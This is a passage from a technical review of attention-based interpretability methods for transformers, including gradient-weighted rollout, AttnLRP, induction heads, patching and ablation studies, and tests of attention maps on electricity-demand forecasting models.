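Gradients can make the scores specific to one output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, start by choosing an output, such as the score for "dog". They then calculate two numbers for every attention weight. One is the gradient, which measures how much the output would respond to a small change in that weight. The other is a relevance score, which the method obtains by dividing the output among the parts of the network, working backwards. It multiplies the two numbers, sets negative products to zero, averages over heads and adds the identity matrix:

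$$\bar A^{(\ell)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(\nabla A^{(\ell,h)} \odot R^{(\ell,h)}\big)^{+} , \qquad C = \bar A^{(L)} \cdots \bar A^{(1)} .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $+$ keeps only positive values. The scores are the row of $C$ for the position that feeds the prediction. Calculating them takes a forward pass and backward passes through the network, which is far less computation than rerunning the model for each token.

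A simpler version uses the attention weight itself in place of the relevance score. It also shows how gradients relate to value norms. If $u_j$ is the transformed value vector of token $j$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of the output $y$ with respect to the head's contribution at position $i$, then

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot (\alpha_{ij}\, u_j) .$$

The value norm measures the whole length of $\alpha_{ij}u_j$, while the gradient-weighted score counts only the part in a direction that changes the output. In the two-token example, the contributions were $(0.009, 0)$ and $(0.1, 0)$. If the output depends only on the second entry, both tokens have a gradient-weighted score of zero, although the lengths of their contributions are unchanged.

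The score still doesn't show what would happen if attention moved elsewhere. If two tokens have the same value vector and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping the weights changes nothing, yet the first token scores nine times as much as the second. The method also discards negative products, so a phrase such as "public holiday" could disappear from the map if it lowers a demand forecast. Repeating the calculation for the negative of the forecast would be one way to find it.

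Chefer and colleagues tested their method on a vision transformer by masking pixels in ImageNet pictures and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, where lower is better, their method scored 17.0 percent and rollout scored 20.1. When they masked the least relevant first, where higher is better, their method scored 54.2 and rollout scored 53.1. Their method had a larger lead when they compared the maps with outlines of the objects, with an average overlap of 62.0 percent against rollout's 55.4. But a model may recognise a ship partly by the water around it, so overlap with the outlines is closer to a test of plausibility.

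Using only the last layer, without multiplying across layers, gave scores of 18.0 and 52.4 on the two masking tests, compared with 24.0 and 45.6 for raw attention. Most of the improvement over raw attention therefore doesn't depend on tracing attention through the whole network.

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) extended the earlier method to cross-attention, which makes it more useful for forecasting models with several kinds of input. According to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), the calculation starts with no relevance between the two kinds of input, such as text and image, and updates it from the attention maps. This avoids rollout's difficulty with non-square matrices.

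### Relevance through the whole network

Gradient-weighted attention still bases its scores on attention matrices. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts with the output value and passes it back through every operation to the input, dividing it at each step among the numbers that produced it. In a linear layer, each input gets credit in proportion to the amount it added. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives rules for the parts of a transformer that earlier versions of LRP handled poorly.

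Attention multiplies weights by values, so AttnLRP splits the credit for each product equally between the two. The half that goes to the values continues back to the tokens that supplied them. The other half passes through the softmax to the scores, and from there to the queries and keys. If $R_i$ is the credit given to weight $\alpha_i$, the credit for its score $s_i$ is

$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R_i - \alpha_i \sum_j R_j\Big) .$$

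In the two-token example, the output was $0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109$, and the scores were 2.2 and 0. Half of each part goes to the weights, which get 0.0045 and 0.05. The formula then gives the first score a credit of

$$2.2 \times (0.0045 - 0.9 \times 0.0545) \approx -0.098 .$$

The negative sign makes sense because a higher score for token 1 would take weight away from token 2, which supplies most of the output. An earlier version of LRP by Ali and colleagues treats the attention weights as fixed, so it would miss this effect.

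The second score gets no credit because it is 0. Adding 1 to both scores would leave the weights unchanged but change the credits to about −0.143 and 0.045. How AttnLRP divides credit between the scores therefore depends partly on an offset that does not affect the model.

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on several models. For the first three columns below, they replaced inputs in order of relevance, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves. The last two columns give the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in the text. Higher is better in every column.

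| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

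AttnLRP did best on all three masking tests. On the vision transformer it also beat KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, which scored 4.71 and needed too much computation to run on the large language models. Gradient-weighted rollout scored nearly as well on the questions, but its maps had more background noise. On Mixtral, the positive scores overlapped with the marked answer by 0.40 for gradient-weighted rollout and 0.72 for AttnLRP. AtMan, which suppresses attention to tokens and reruns the model, had the highest overlap, at 0.83.

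Rollout's negative scores for Llama 2 mean that replacing the tokens rollout ranked lowest did more damage than replacing those it ranked highest. Llama 2 has a causal mask and an attention sink, so rollout may have ranked early tokens highest regardless of their content.

AttnLRP's lead on images with the vision transformer comes mostly from a setting that reduces noise in linear layers, rather than from its new attention rules. With the same setting, the score for Ali and colleagues' older version rose from 2.53 to 6.06, almost matching AttnLRP. On Mixtral, without this setting, AttnLRP found the answer for 96 percent of questions and the older version for 50 percent.

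AttnLRP doesn't need a separate run for each token, as masking tokens one at a time does. Its memory-saving form takes two forward runs and one backward pass. But it needs a rule for every kind of operation, and its noise setting needs adjusting for image models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the first problem by working through the graph of basic operations that software already records when calculating gradients. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP also needs to attribute relevance to position, and that leaving it out is a serious gap for models with strong position bias.

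Methods that multiply inputs by gradients can also miss the influence of a numerical input whose value is 0. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version of AttnLRP to a trained forecaster, multiplying each input by a modified gradient. If the inputs are standardised, an average temperature becomes 0 and gets no relevance, even if a slightly higher temperature would change the forecast. The paper averages the absolute scores over many samples, which reduces the problem for an overall ranking but not for explaining a single forecast.

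### Scores that point the wrong way

A token can matter a great deal by working against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check for this by taking the token $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removing it and measuring the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y} .$$

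Removing a token with a positive score should lower confidence, so $\Delta C$ should be positive. If confidence rises instead, the method has failed on that example. Removing a token with a negative score should raise confidence. They averaged over three ways of removing a token because any single way might produce unnatural inputs.

The table gives failure rates in percent. The first column covers simpler attention models, mostly built on LSTMs and convolutional networks. The second covers two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images.

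| Method | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Raw attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Value norms | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Rollout | – | 43.4 |
| LRP on the last attention layer | – | 46.1 |
| Input times gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention times gradient, last layer | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Chefer and colleagues' first method | – | 26.5 |
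| Chefer and colleagues' second method | – | 21.2 |

For the transformers, raw attention and rollout were hardly better than random scores. Adding value norms helped only slightly, but combining attention with gradients helped much more. Chefer and colleagues' second method also did best on the four other measures that Liu and colleagues used for transformers. For the simpler models, the best method depended on the measure. Attention times gradient had the fewest failures, but integrated gradients did better on tests that removed or kept several tokens at once.

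The test records only the direction of a change, so a rise in confidence of 0.0001 counts as a failure just like a rise of 0.5. If an image contains many redundant regions, removing one may barely change confidence, and the direction of that change may be nearly random. A failure rate of 45 percent therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of the highlighted regions strongly lowered confidence in the answer.

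Liu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the sign of the gradient, which raw attention lacks, but their results support this only in part. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, attention alone failed 31 percent of the time and attention times gradient failed 2 percent. Using only the gradient's sign lowered the failure rate to 16 percent, and using only its size lowered it to 15 percent. The size seems to help just as much as the sign, perhaps because it reduces the weight given to tokens that hardly affect the prediction.

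### Why agreement isn't validation

Neely and colleagues (2022) found that attribution methods often agree poorly with one another. Checking attention against SHAP or gradients is simpler than running new experiments, but the result therefore depends on which method serves as the reference. In Achtibat and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients found the answer for 68 percent of questions on Mixtral but only 10 percent on Flan-T5, so agreement with it would be weak support for attention on Flan-T5.

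Even accurate methods can give different results because they measure different things. Suppose a forecast depends only on the higher of two scaled temperature readings, 1 and 0.9, and that removing a reading sets it to 0. The table shows how much credit each method gives each reading.

| Method | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Removing one reading | 0.1 | 0 |
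| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a reading, removal measures the effect of losing one reading, and the Shapley value averages the effect of adding a reading over the orders in which the readings could be added. Attention weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would match the Shapley values exactly and the gradient poorly. Neither comparison would show whether the model used those weights to combine the readings.

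Two methods can also agree because they share a fault. If both favour the first token, their rankings will correlate even when that token's content is irrelevant. Agreement can suggest which inputs to test, but someone still has to change those inputs and check the forecast. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP scores with the effect of removing each token.

### Rollout or gradients for image inspection?

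The choice of test can also decide which method looks best. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* proposes that an explanation works better when it uses the same internal parts that the model uses to make its decision. By this reasoning, rollout should suit a vision transformer better than Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method developed for convolutional networks. The researchers tested this on models that recognise defect patterns on maps of silicon wafers. They used a deletion test, in which deleted pixels are set to zero and lower scores are better.

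Their main comparison uses rollout on a small vision transformer (0.211, where lower is better) and Grad-CAM on three other models (0.432 to 0.525), so the difference could come from the models. In a fairer test that applied both methods to the same transformer, Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than a random order and far worse than rollout's 0.221. Attention from the final layer alone averaged 0.367 over three training runs, so tracing attention through the layers helped in this case.

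Rollout also beat Grad-CAM in earlier tests on vision transformers by Chefer and colleagues and by Achtibat and colleagues. But Grad-CAM is a weak representative of gradient methods for transformers, and the audit didn't include gradient-weighted attention or AttnLRP. Rollout's advantage also doesn't extend to language models. Achtibat and colleagues found that on Mixtral, Grad-CAM located the answer for 82 percent of questions and rollout for 5 percent.

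RISE, the random-masking method, scored 0.093 on the same wafer transformer, much better than rollout, but needed 4,000 runs per image. On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects, RISE had the better deletion score (0.656 against 0.770 for rollout), but rollout's map overlapped more with the actual defects (0.244 against 0.116). An inspector might well prefer the rollout map, even though it was less faithful.

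The scores also depended on how pixels were removed. When the researchers blurred pixels on the wafer maps instead of setting them to zero, rollout's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on one of the convolutional networks had the best score, 0.559. Blurring may leave enough of a small defect visible for the model to recognise it. The audit doesn't report a score for blurring pixels in random order, so it is unclear whether rollout still did better than chance. In forecasting models, replacing a temperature with zero, its seasonal average or another day's reading could likewise produce different rankings of methods.

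## Can attention patterns show the steps of a model's reasoning?

The claim that an attention map records a model's reasoning is the most ambitious of the four about "heatwave". Attribution methods can't establish it, because they score the inputs but don't describe what happens between input and output. An attention pattern might be better evidence if researchers can state what a head does, predict its pattern from that, and show that disrupting the pattern disrupts the behaviour.

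### Heads that continue a repeated sequence

Induction heads in language models come closest to meeting this standard. They continue sequences that have appeared before. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head at the next "Mrs" attends to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to produce it again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by two properties, measured on repeated sequences of random tokens. Prefix matching means the head attends to the token that followed the current one after its previous occurrence. Copying means the head's output raises the probability of the token it attends to.

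Two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. The earlier head copies each token's content into the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also contains the information that "Mrs" came before it. The induction head finds that position by matching the current "Mrs" with the copied information. If $x_i$ is the vector at the current "Mrs" and $x_j$ is the vector at "Dursley", the attention score depends on $x_i W_{QK}\,x_j^\top$, and the head passes on $x_j W_{OV}$. $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices, and $W_{OV}$ combines the value matrix and output projection.

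Of these two matrices, only $W_{QK}$ affects the head's attention map. If $W_{OV}$ had the opposite sign, the head would have the same attention map but would make the repetition less likely.

This account predicts that one-layer transformers can't form induction heads, because they have no earlier head to record the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues tested the prediction by mixing each key with the one before it:

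$$k_j \;\rightarrow\; \sigma(a)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(a)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where the model learns $a$ and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models showed a sharp improvement in using earlier text that ordinary one-layer models never show. Removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward networks also eliminated almost all of this ability. The researchers consider their evidence weaker for models with feed-forward networks, and they ran no ablations on their largest models.

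Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They gave each model labelled examples and asked it to label a new one. One task was to recognise letter strings that repeat, such as "X H X H", and another was to sort pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The labels were meaningless words like "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to learn the rule from the examples.

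They ablated the 3 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and, as a control, the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. They also ran a test that kept the induction heads but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to it. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 50 on the letters and 25 on the words.

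| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads ablated | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama, words | 78.3 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, letters | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, words | 77.3 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 73.1 |

In Llama, blocking the pattern did nearly as much damage as ablating the heads, and in InternLM2 it did more. The extra damage may arise because a blocked head's weights still sum to 1, so it passes on content from the wrong tokens, while an ablated head contributes only its average output.

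This is unusually direct evidence, since the experiment changed the attention pattern itself. But the block hid every example's label from these heads when the model answered, because the labels and the model's answer all follow a colon. The damage shows that the heads need to attend to the labels, but not that they find the right label by matching the examples.

A clear induction pattern also doesn't guarantee that a particular head matters. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in all eight small models it examined, while the expected score for a random head is about 0.011. Zeroing the top head harmed copying significantly more than zeroing random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family.

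Strong attention is also a poor guide to which heads matter. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which heads with large weights on neighbouring tokens were among the least important, while heads that responded to rare words were essential despite their lower average attention.

### Why a head attends where it does

An attention pattern is the result of earlier computation. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) examined this for induction heads, using sequences in which the next token depends on a hidden context. If A leads to B in one context and to C in another, finding an earlier A isn't enough to predict the next token.

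The researchers looked for heads whose outputs revealed the current context and then zeroed them. The model's predictions became less accurate, and its induction heads became worse at attending to the right tokens. Zeroing the same number of other heads did much less harm. The induction heads evidently relied on the context-revealing heads to identify which earlier examples were relevant, but an attention map of the induction heads alone would show only which examples they attended to.

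### Recovering a reasoning tree

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to recover a whole reasoning process from attention. They represented the correct process as a tree. For example, to find the third-smallest of 16 numbers, a model might find the three smallest and then choose the largest of them.

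They averaged attention over heads and kept only the weights from the last token, where the model makes its prediction. A simple classifier then used these weights to predict which inputs belonged to the tree and at which level. A score of 0 means the weights were no more informative than those of an untrained model, and 100 means the classifier was always right.

| Model and task | Model's accuracy (%) | Score for finding the inputs | Score for finding their levels |
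|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, third-smallest number, before training on the task | 0 | 13.5 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2, third-smallest number, after training | 98.2 | 91.6 | 95.8 |
| LLaMA, logic puzzle with 4 statements | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 |
| LLaMA, logic puzzle with 24 statements | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 |
| LLaMA trained on the puzzles, 24 statements | 100 | 17.3 | 94.4 |
| LLaMA, science questions | 56.3 | 97.5 | 61.7 |

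The results for GPT-2 fit the proposed steps well. The early layers were enough to identify the smallest numbers, but the classifier couldn't reliably pick out the answer among them until layer 10 of 12.

LLaMA's attention is harder to read as a record of its reasoning. After training, the model solved every puzzle, although its attention barely indicated which of the 24 statements it needed. On the science questions, its attention indicated the relevant statements almost perfectly, but the model answered only 56 percent of them correctly. This resembles the vision-language models that attended to the evidence even when they answered wrongly.

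Hou and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses the heads that carry this information. Removing the 10 percent of heads most focused on numbers of a particular size caused a large drop in accuracy, while removing the 40 percent most focused on particular positions had little effect on it. They conclude that the model follows the tree.

But any method of finding the third-smallest number has to compare sizes, even one that ranks all 16 at once, so removing size-sensitive heads would damage any of these methods. A stronger test would change which numbers the early layers select and check whether the later layers choose their answer from the altered set.

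For LLaMA, the evidence is a correlation of 0.71 between accuracy and the score for finding levels, measured across random samples of logic puzzles. Both tended to fall as the puzzles contained more irrelevant statements, so difficulty could explain part of the correlation. The puzzles needed at most one step beyond selecting the relevant statements, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that harder reasoning remains untested.

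### Important sentences in written reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers visible steps to change. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B on ten maths problems that it solves 25 to 75 percent of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, with an average length of 144 sentences, and measured each sentence's importance in three ways:

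- **Attention.** They averaged the weights between every pair of sentences and looked for heads that concentrate on a few earlier ones. They call these receiver heads. A sentence's score is the attention it gets through these heads from sentences at least four places later.
- **Resampling.** They let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning, and measured how much the final answers or later sentences changed.
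- **Suppression.** They blocked all attention to a sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the predictions for later sentences changed.

In one problem, the model had to find how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. It first multiplied the number of digits, five, by four and got 20. It then proposed converting the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed that this proposal sharply raised the chance of a correct answer. Attention through the receiver heads divided the solution into sensible stages, such as the conversion and the later checks.

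Across all 20 solutions, the link was much weaker. A sentence's attention score had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling, and 0.19 under suppression. The correlation with resampling was positive in 18 solutions, so it is probably not due to chance, but the scores would often rank two sentences in the wrong order. The correlation between resampling and suppression was itself only 0.20, partly because resampling includes indirect effects and suppression is meant to isolate direct ones.

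Attention and resampling also gave different results for sentences in which the model checks its work. Receiver heads attended strongly to these sentences, but resampling them had little effect on the final answer. That would make sense if most checks confirm what the model has already worked out. Plans and changes of direction scored highly on both measures.

Bogdan and colleagues tested the receiver heads by removing them. The intact model, which has 1,920 heads, answered 64.1 percent of a set of problems correctly. Removing the 512 strongest receiver heads lowered accuracy to 27.7 percent, while removing 512 mostly different heads from the same layers lowered it to 37.3 percent. With 256 heads removed, accuracy was 48.8 and 52.7 percent, respectively. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the model doesn't depend on them alone.

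A sentence's position also affects its attention score, because early sentences share attention with fewer others and late sentences are closer to the ones that attend to them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but they corrected for it only by ignoring nearby sentences.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) nevertheless uses attention from receiver heads to judge which sentences are influential, which avoids hundreds of extra runs per sentence. But with correlations of about 0.2, the scores are better suited to choosing which sentences to test than to replacing the test.

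### The right category but the wrong ranking

Attention can be informative about a broad category but misleading about its members, as one mathematical task shows. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer to tell whether an elliptic curve, given by an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, has rank 0 or 1. The rank measures how many independent rational solutions the equation has. The model's input was a list of 128 numbers called Frobenius traces. The traces at prime positions determine all the others. For example, the trace at position 26 is the product of those at positions 2 and 13.

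The model was correct about 99 percent of the time, and its attention reflected the special role of primes. Across 50 trained models, 198 of 200 first-layer heads gave more weight to prime positions than to composite ones.

To find out which positions mattered, Konda patched one position at a time in one of these models, using 200 pairs of curves with different ranks. An effect of 1 would mean that patching moved the output all the way to the model's output for the curve that supplied the vector. The attention weights below come from one first-layer head.

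| Position | Attention weight | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | below 0.01 | 0.034 |
| 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| 19 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 7 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| 47 | below 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 11 | 0.101 | below 0.01 |

The primes 11 and 13 received the most attention, but patching ranked 31 first and 13 second, with 11 outside the top ten. The top ten also included three composite positions that received negligible attention. A reader of the attention map would correctly conclude that the model relies mainly on primes, but would misidentify which primes matter most.

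Most of the calculation happened outside attention. The attention heads accounted for less than 15 percent of the variation in the output, and 20 neurons in the second layer's feed-forward network were enough to tell the ranks apart almost perfectly. The most informative neuron weighted the primes almost exactly as in the Mestre–Nagao sum, a known formula for estimating rank that weights the trace at prime $p$ in proportion to $\log p / p$.

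The patching results are also hard to reconcile with that formula. A trace at $p$ can be as large as $2\sqrt p$, so its largest possible contribution is proportional to $2\log p/\sqrt p$. This is 1.45 for 11 and 1.23 for 31, which suggests that 11 should matter at least as much as 31. The patching effects are also all small, and Konda reports them without margins of error. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the attention ranking, but the patching ranking may not be exactly right either.

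### The same pattern for different conclusions

In some models, the attention pattern stays the same when the conclusion changes. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny transformers on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol represents a cause and the other two its effects. Each symbol is either plus or minus, and each effect matches the cause with a fixed probability.

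When both effects come first, the model has to infer the cause from them. If each effect matches the cause 80 percent of the time and both are plus, the probability that the cause is plus is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94 .$$

If the effects disagree, the probability is 0.5.

Each model has two layers with one head each. Attention is sparse in one layer, concentrating on a few positions, and diffuse in the other. Mohammadpour and Franke patched each part from a run with different evidence and measured how much of the difference in output it carried over. Diffuse attention carried almost none of the difference, while the residual connection alone carried 0.469 of it. Sparse attention carried a large fraction, about 0.53 if the shares add up, and together with the residual connection accounted for the whole difference.

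Sparse attention was therefore essential, but its pattern depended only on position. The pattern would be the same whether the two effects agree, which makes the answer 94 percent, or disagree, which makes it 50 percent. The two cases differ in the content of the vectors. Attention and the residual connection together roughly average the vectors of the two effects, so a plus and a minus cancel.

An average of two pluses points in the same direction as a single plus, so it can't represent the doubled evidence. The final normalisation step mostly makes up for this by scaling up the overall vector, which is shorter after two effects than after one. This strengthens the prediction.

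Mohammadpour and Franke then changed the vector after attention along the direction that seemed to represent the model's belief about the cause. If that direction does represent an inferred cause, the change should affect the predictions for both the cause and the effect that hasn't appeared yet. Both predictions moved approximately as Bayes's rule requires. This is good evidence of an intermediate reasoning step, but it comes from changing the content of a vector, and an attention map doesn't show that content.

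### Increasing attention on purpose

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tests whether language models do better when they give more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers think help models carry context forward. It adds a constant to the attention score of each of these tokens, in all layers and heads. At the strongest setting, this raised attention to the tokens by 16 to 24 percent. In OPT-1.3B, for example, the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131.

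The models' use of earlier text did not improve overall:

- GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance.
- LLaMA-3.2-3B became worse by up to 5.0 percentage points, although this result comes from only two random seeds.
- OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and became worse by up to 1.5 points at long ones, for a net effect of about zero.

Adding new commas between clauses helped some models more than adding random words. The paper concludes that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive.

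The experiment only partly supports this. The researchers confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five places back, while many of the null results concern tokens 40 to 90 places back. The rise is also surprisingly small, given that adding 2 to a score multiplies that token's weight relative to an unchanged one by about 7.4, so the change may not have worked quite as intended. Even if it did, training may already have set attention to these tokens at about the right level, in which case raising it would not help, however important the tokens were.

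### What interventions can miss

Patching and ablation give stronger evidence than attention maps, but like deleting words, they can put a model in a state that no real input would produce. For example, copying the trace at position 13 without changing the one at position 26 usually creates a list of traces that no elliptic curve could have. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with suppression, since the model wasn't trained on text with one sentence hidden. Mean ablation reduces the risk but, as Kadem and Zheng note, doesn't remove it.

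Backup heads are one reason the effects of removing heads separately may not add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose two heads both pass on the word "heatwave", and a demand forecast rises by 5 units if at least one of them does. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the forecast by 5. If the forecast instead rises only when both heads pass on the word, removing either one lowers it by 5, and so does removing both, but the separate effects add up to 10.

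This may be why zeroing the top induction head had little effect in GPT-2, since Olsson and colleagues warn that similar heads can mask one another's importance. It may also help explain why Bogdan and colleagues could remove 128 heads without a significant loss of accuracy. They suggest that long written reasoning gives the model many chances to correct its errors.

The result of patching also depends on the comparison run. If two elliptic curves have the same trace at position 11, copying it from one to the other can't change anything, even if the model relies on it. Similarly, resampling gives an unreliable estimate when the model nearly always writes the same sentence at some point, because few of the 100 replacements will differ in meaning.

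Mohammadpour and Franke dealt with this by choosing runs whose final groups of symbols were identical up to the last one. They got the same result when they repeated the test with unrelated earlier symbols. In a demand forecast, replacing a bulletin about a July heatwave with one about January snow would change both the temperature and the season. Replacing it with one about a cool July day would isolate the effect of heat much better.

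## Do attention-based explanations of forecasts survive testing?

Most tests of attention as an explanation have used language models, but researchers have run several on forecasting models. Forecasts suit these tests well. A demand forecast, for example, peaks at a definite hour, so researchers can check whether attention is concentrated on that hour. They can also write an input text that contains the answer, leave out a whole kind of input, or overwrite the attention weights and measure how much the error grows.

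### The hour of peak demand

Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026), in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, studied a model that forecasts Panama's hourly electricity demand for the next day. The model turns the past week's demand into an image, and a vision transformer condenses the image into one summary vector. Partway through the network, this vector attends to 24 tokens, one for each hour of the coming day. Each token holds the weather at three places and some calendar information, such as whether the day is a holiday. (The weather comes from historical records, so the model in effect has perfect weather forecasts.)

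Averaging over the eight heads gives one attention weight per hour. A reader might well assume that the hour with the largest weight accounts for the predicted peak. Akamatsu and Yamanaka tested this on the 31 days of January 2019 by comparing several guesses at the peak hour with the actual one.

| Guess | Median error (hours) | Exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the forecast | 0 | 51.6 |
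| Peak hour one week earlier | 0 | 51.6 |
| Hour with the most attention | 5 | 0 |

The forecast's peak was closer to the real peak on 27 days, the attention peak was closer on 2, and they tied on 2. The previous week's peak hour was as accurate as the forecast, so the model could probably predict the peak's timing from past demand alone.

When attention is spread out, the single hour with the most weight can be almost arbitrary, so Akamatsu and Yamanaka also measured the total weight within an hour of each peak. They divided this total by the share those hours would receive if every hour had equal weight. The ratio was 1.16 around the real peak, 1.14 around last week's peak and 1.11 around the forecast's own peak. A ratio of 1.16 means that the three hours received 14.5 percent of the weight instead of 12.5 percent. The ratio for the forecast's own peak was the lowest, although it matters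 most because an explanation of a forecast should reflect what the model predicted, even on days when the model was wrong.

However, the attention weights were not noise, since the daily patterns had an average correlation of 0.83 with the overall average pattern. When the researchers replaced the weather in every token with its average from the training data, the 24 tokens differed in little except position. Attention became nearly even, and the figure around the real peak fell from 1.16 to 1.00. Position bias therefore doesn't explain the pattern, because a strong built-in preference for certain hours would have survived the change.

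People often present an attention map as an explanation because it is smooth, stable and responsive to the inputs. This map had all three properties but did not show where the peak was.

Akamatsu and Yamanaka point out that the hours the model attends to need not be the hours of peak demand. The summary vector attends to all 24 hours, and the model uses the result for the whole forecast, so the weight on 10 a.m. is not specific to the forecast for 10 a.m. The tokens also describe weather rather than demand, and weather can affect demand later in the day. For example, a hot morning might raise demand in the afternoon.

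The mismatch therefore rules out the interpretation that attention marks the hour of the peak, but the forecast may still depend on the weather at the attended hours. To test this, one could change the weather data at those hours, then at others, and compare the forecasts. Akamatsu and Yamanaka report how averaging the weather data changed the attention, but not how it changed the forecast. They describe the experiment as a test of sensitivity rather than of cause.

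### Three training runs

The researchers also trained the model from three random starting points and compared the results on 30 days.

| Run | Median error of forecast peak (hours) | Median error of attention peak (hours) | Attention peak exactly right (%) | Days forecast was closer | Days attention was closer | Correlation with average pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 26 | 2 | 0.82 |
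| 2 | 0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 25 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 22 | 2 | 0.89 |

In every run, the forecast found the peak better than attention did. But the gap varied a lot, and someone who had trained only the third model could easily have published a map on which attention seems to find the peak.

Even a close match like this could be a coincidence, because attention in the third model hardly changes from day to day and demand often peaks at the same hour as a week earlier. Days with an unusual peak hour would make a better test, because attention would have to move with the peak to match it.

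The study covers one month, one country and one unusual architecture. Neighbouring days share most of their input history, so the 31 days provide less evidence than 31 independent forecasts would. These limits do little to weaken the evidence that a convincing map can be wrong, but they leave open how often that happens.

### Text that contains the answer

*UniCast*'s text described numbers that the forecaster already had. In *From Text to Forecasts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used text about the future. They calculated statistics for the forecast period of real series from a financial dataset and had the language model GPT-5.2 turn them into prose. Because they knew what information each text contained, they could label every token as signal or redundant.

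They then compared the average cross-attention weight on the two kinds of token:

$$R = \log \frac{\text{average weight on signal tokens}}{\text{average weight on redundant tokens}} .$$

A positive $R$ means that signal tokens get more weight on average than redundant ones. Suppose a text has 10 signal tokens and 90 redundant ones, and the signal tokens receive 5 percent of the attention in total. Signal tokens then average 0.005 each and redundant tokens about 0.0106, so $R$ is about −0.75.

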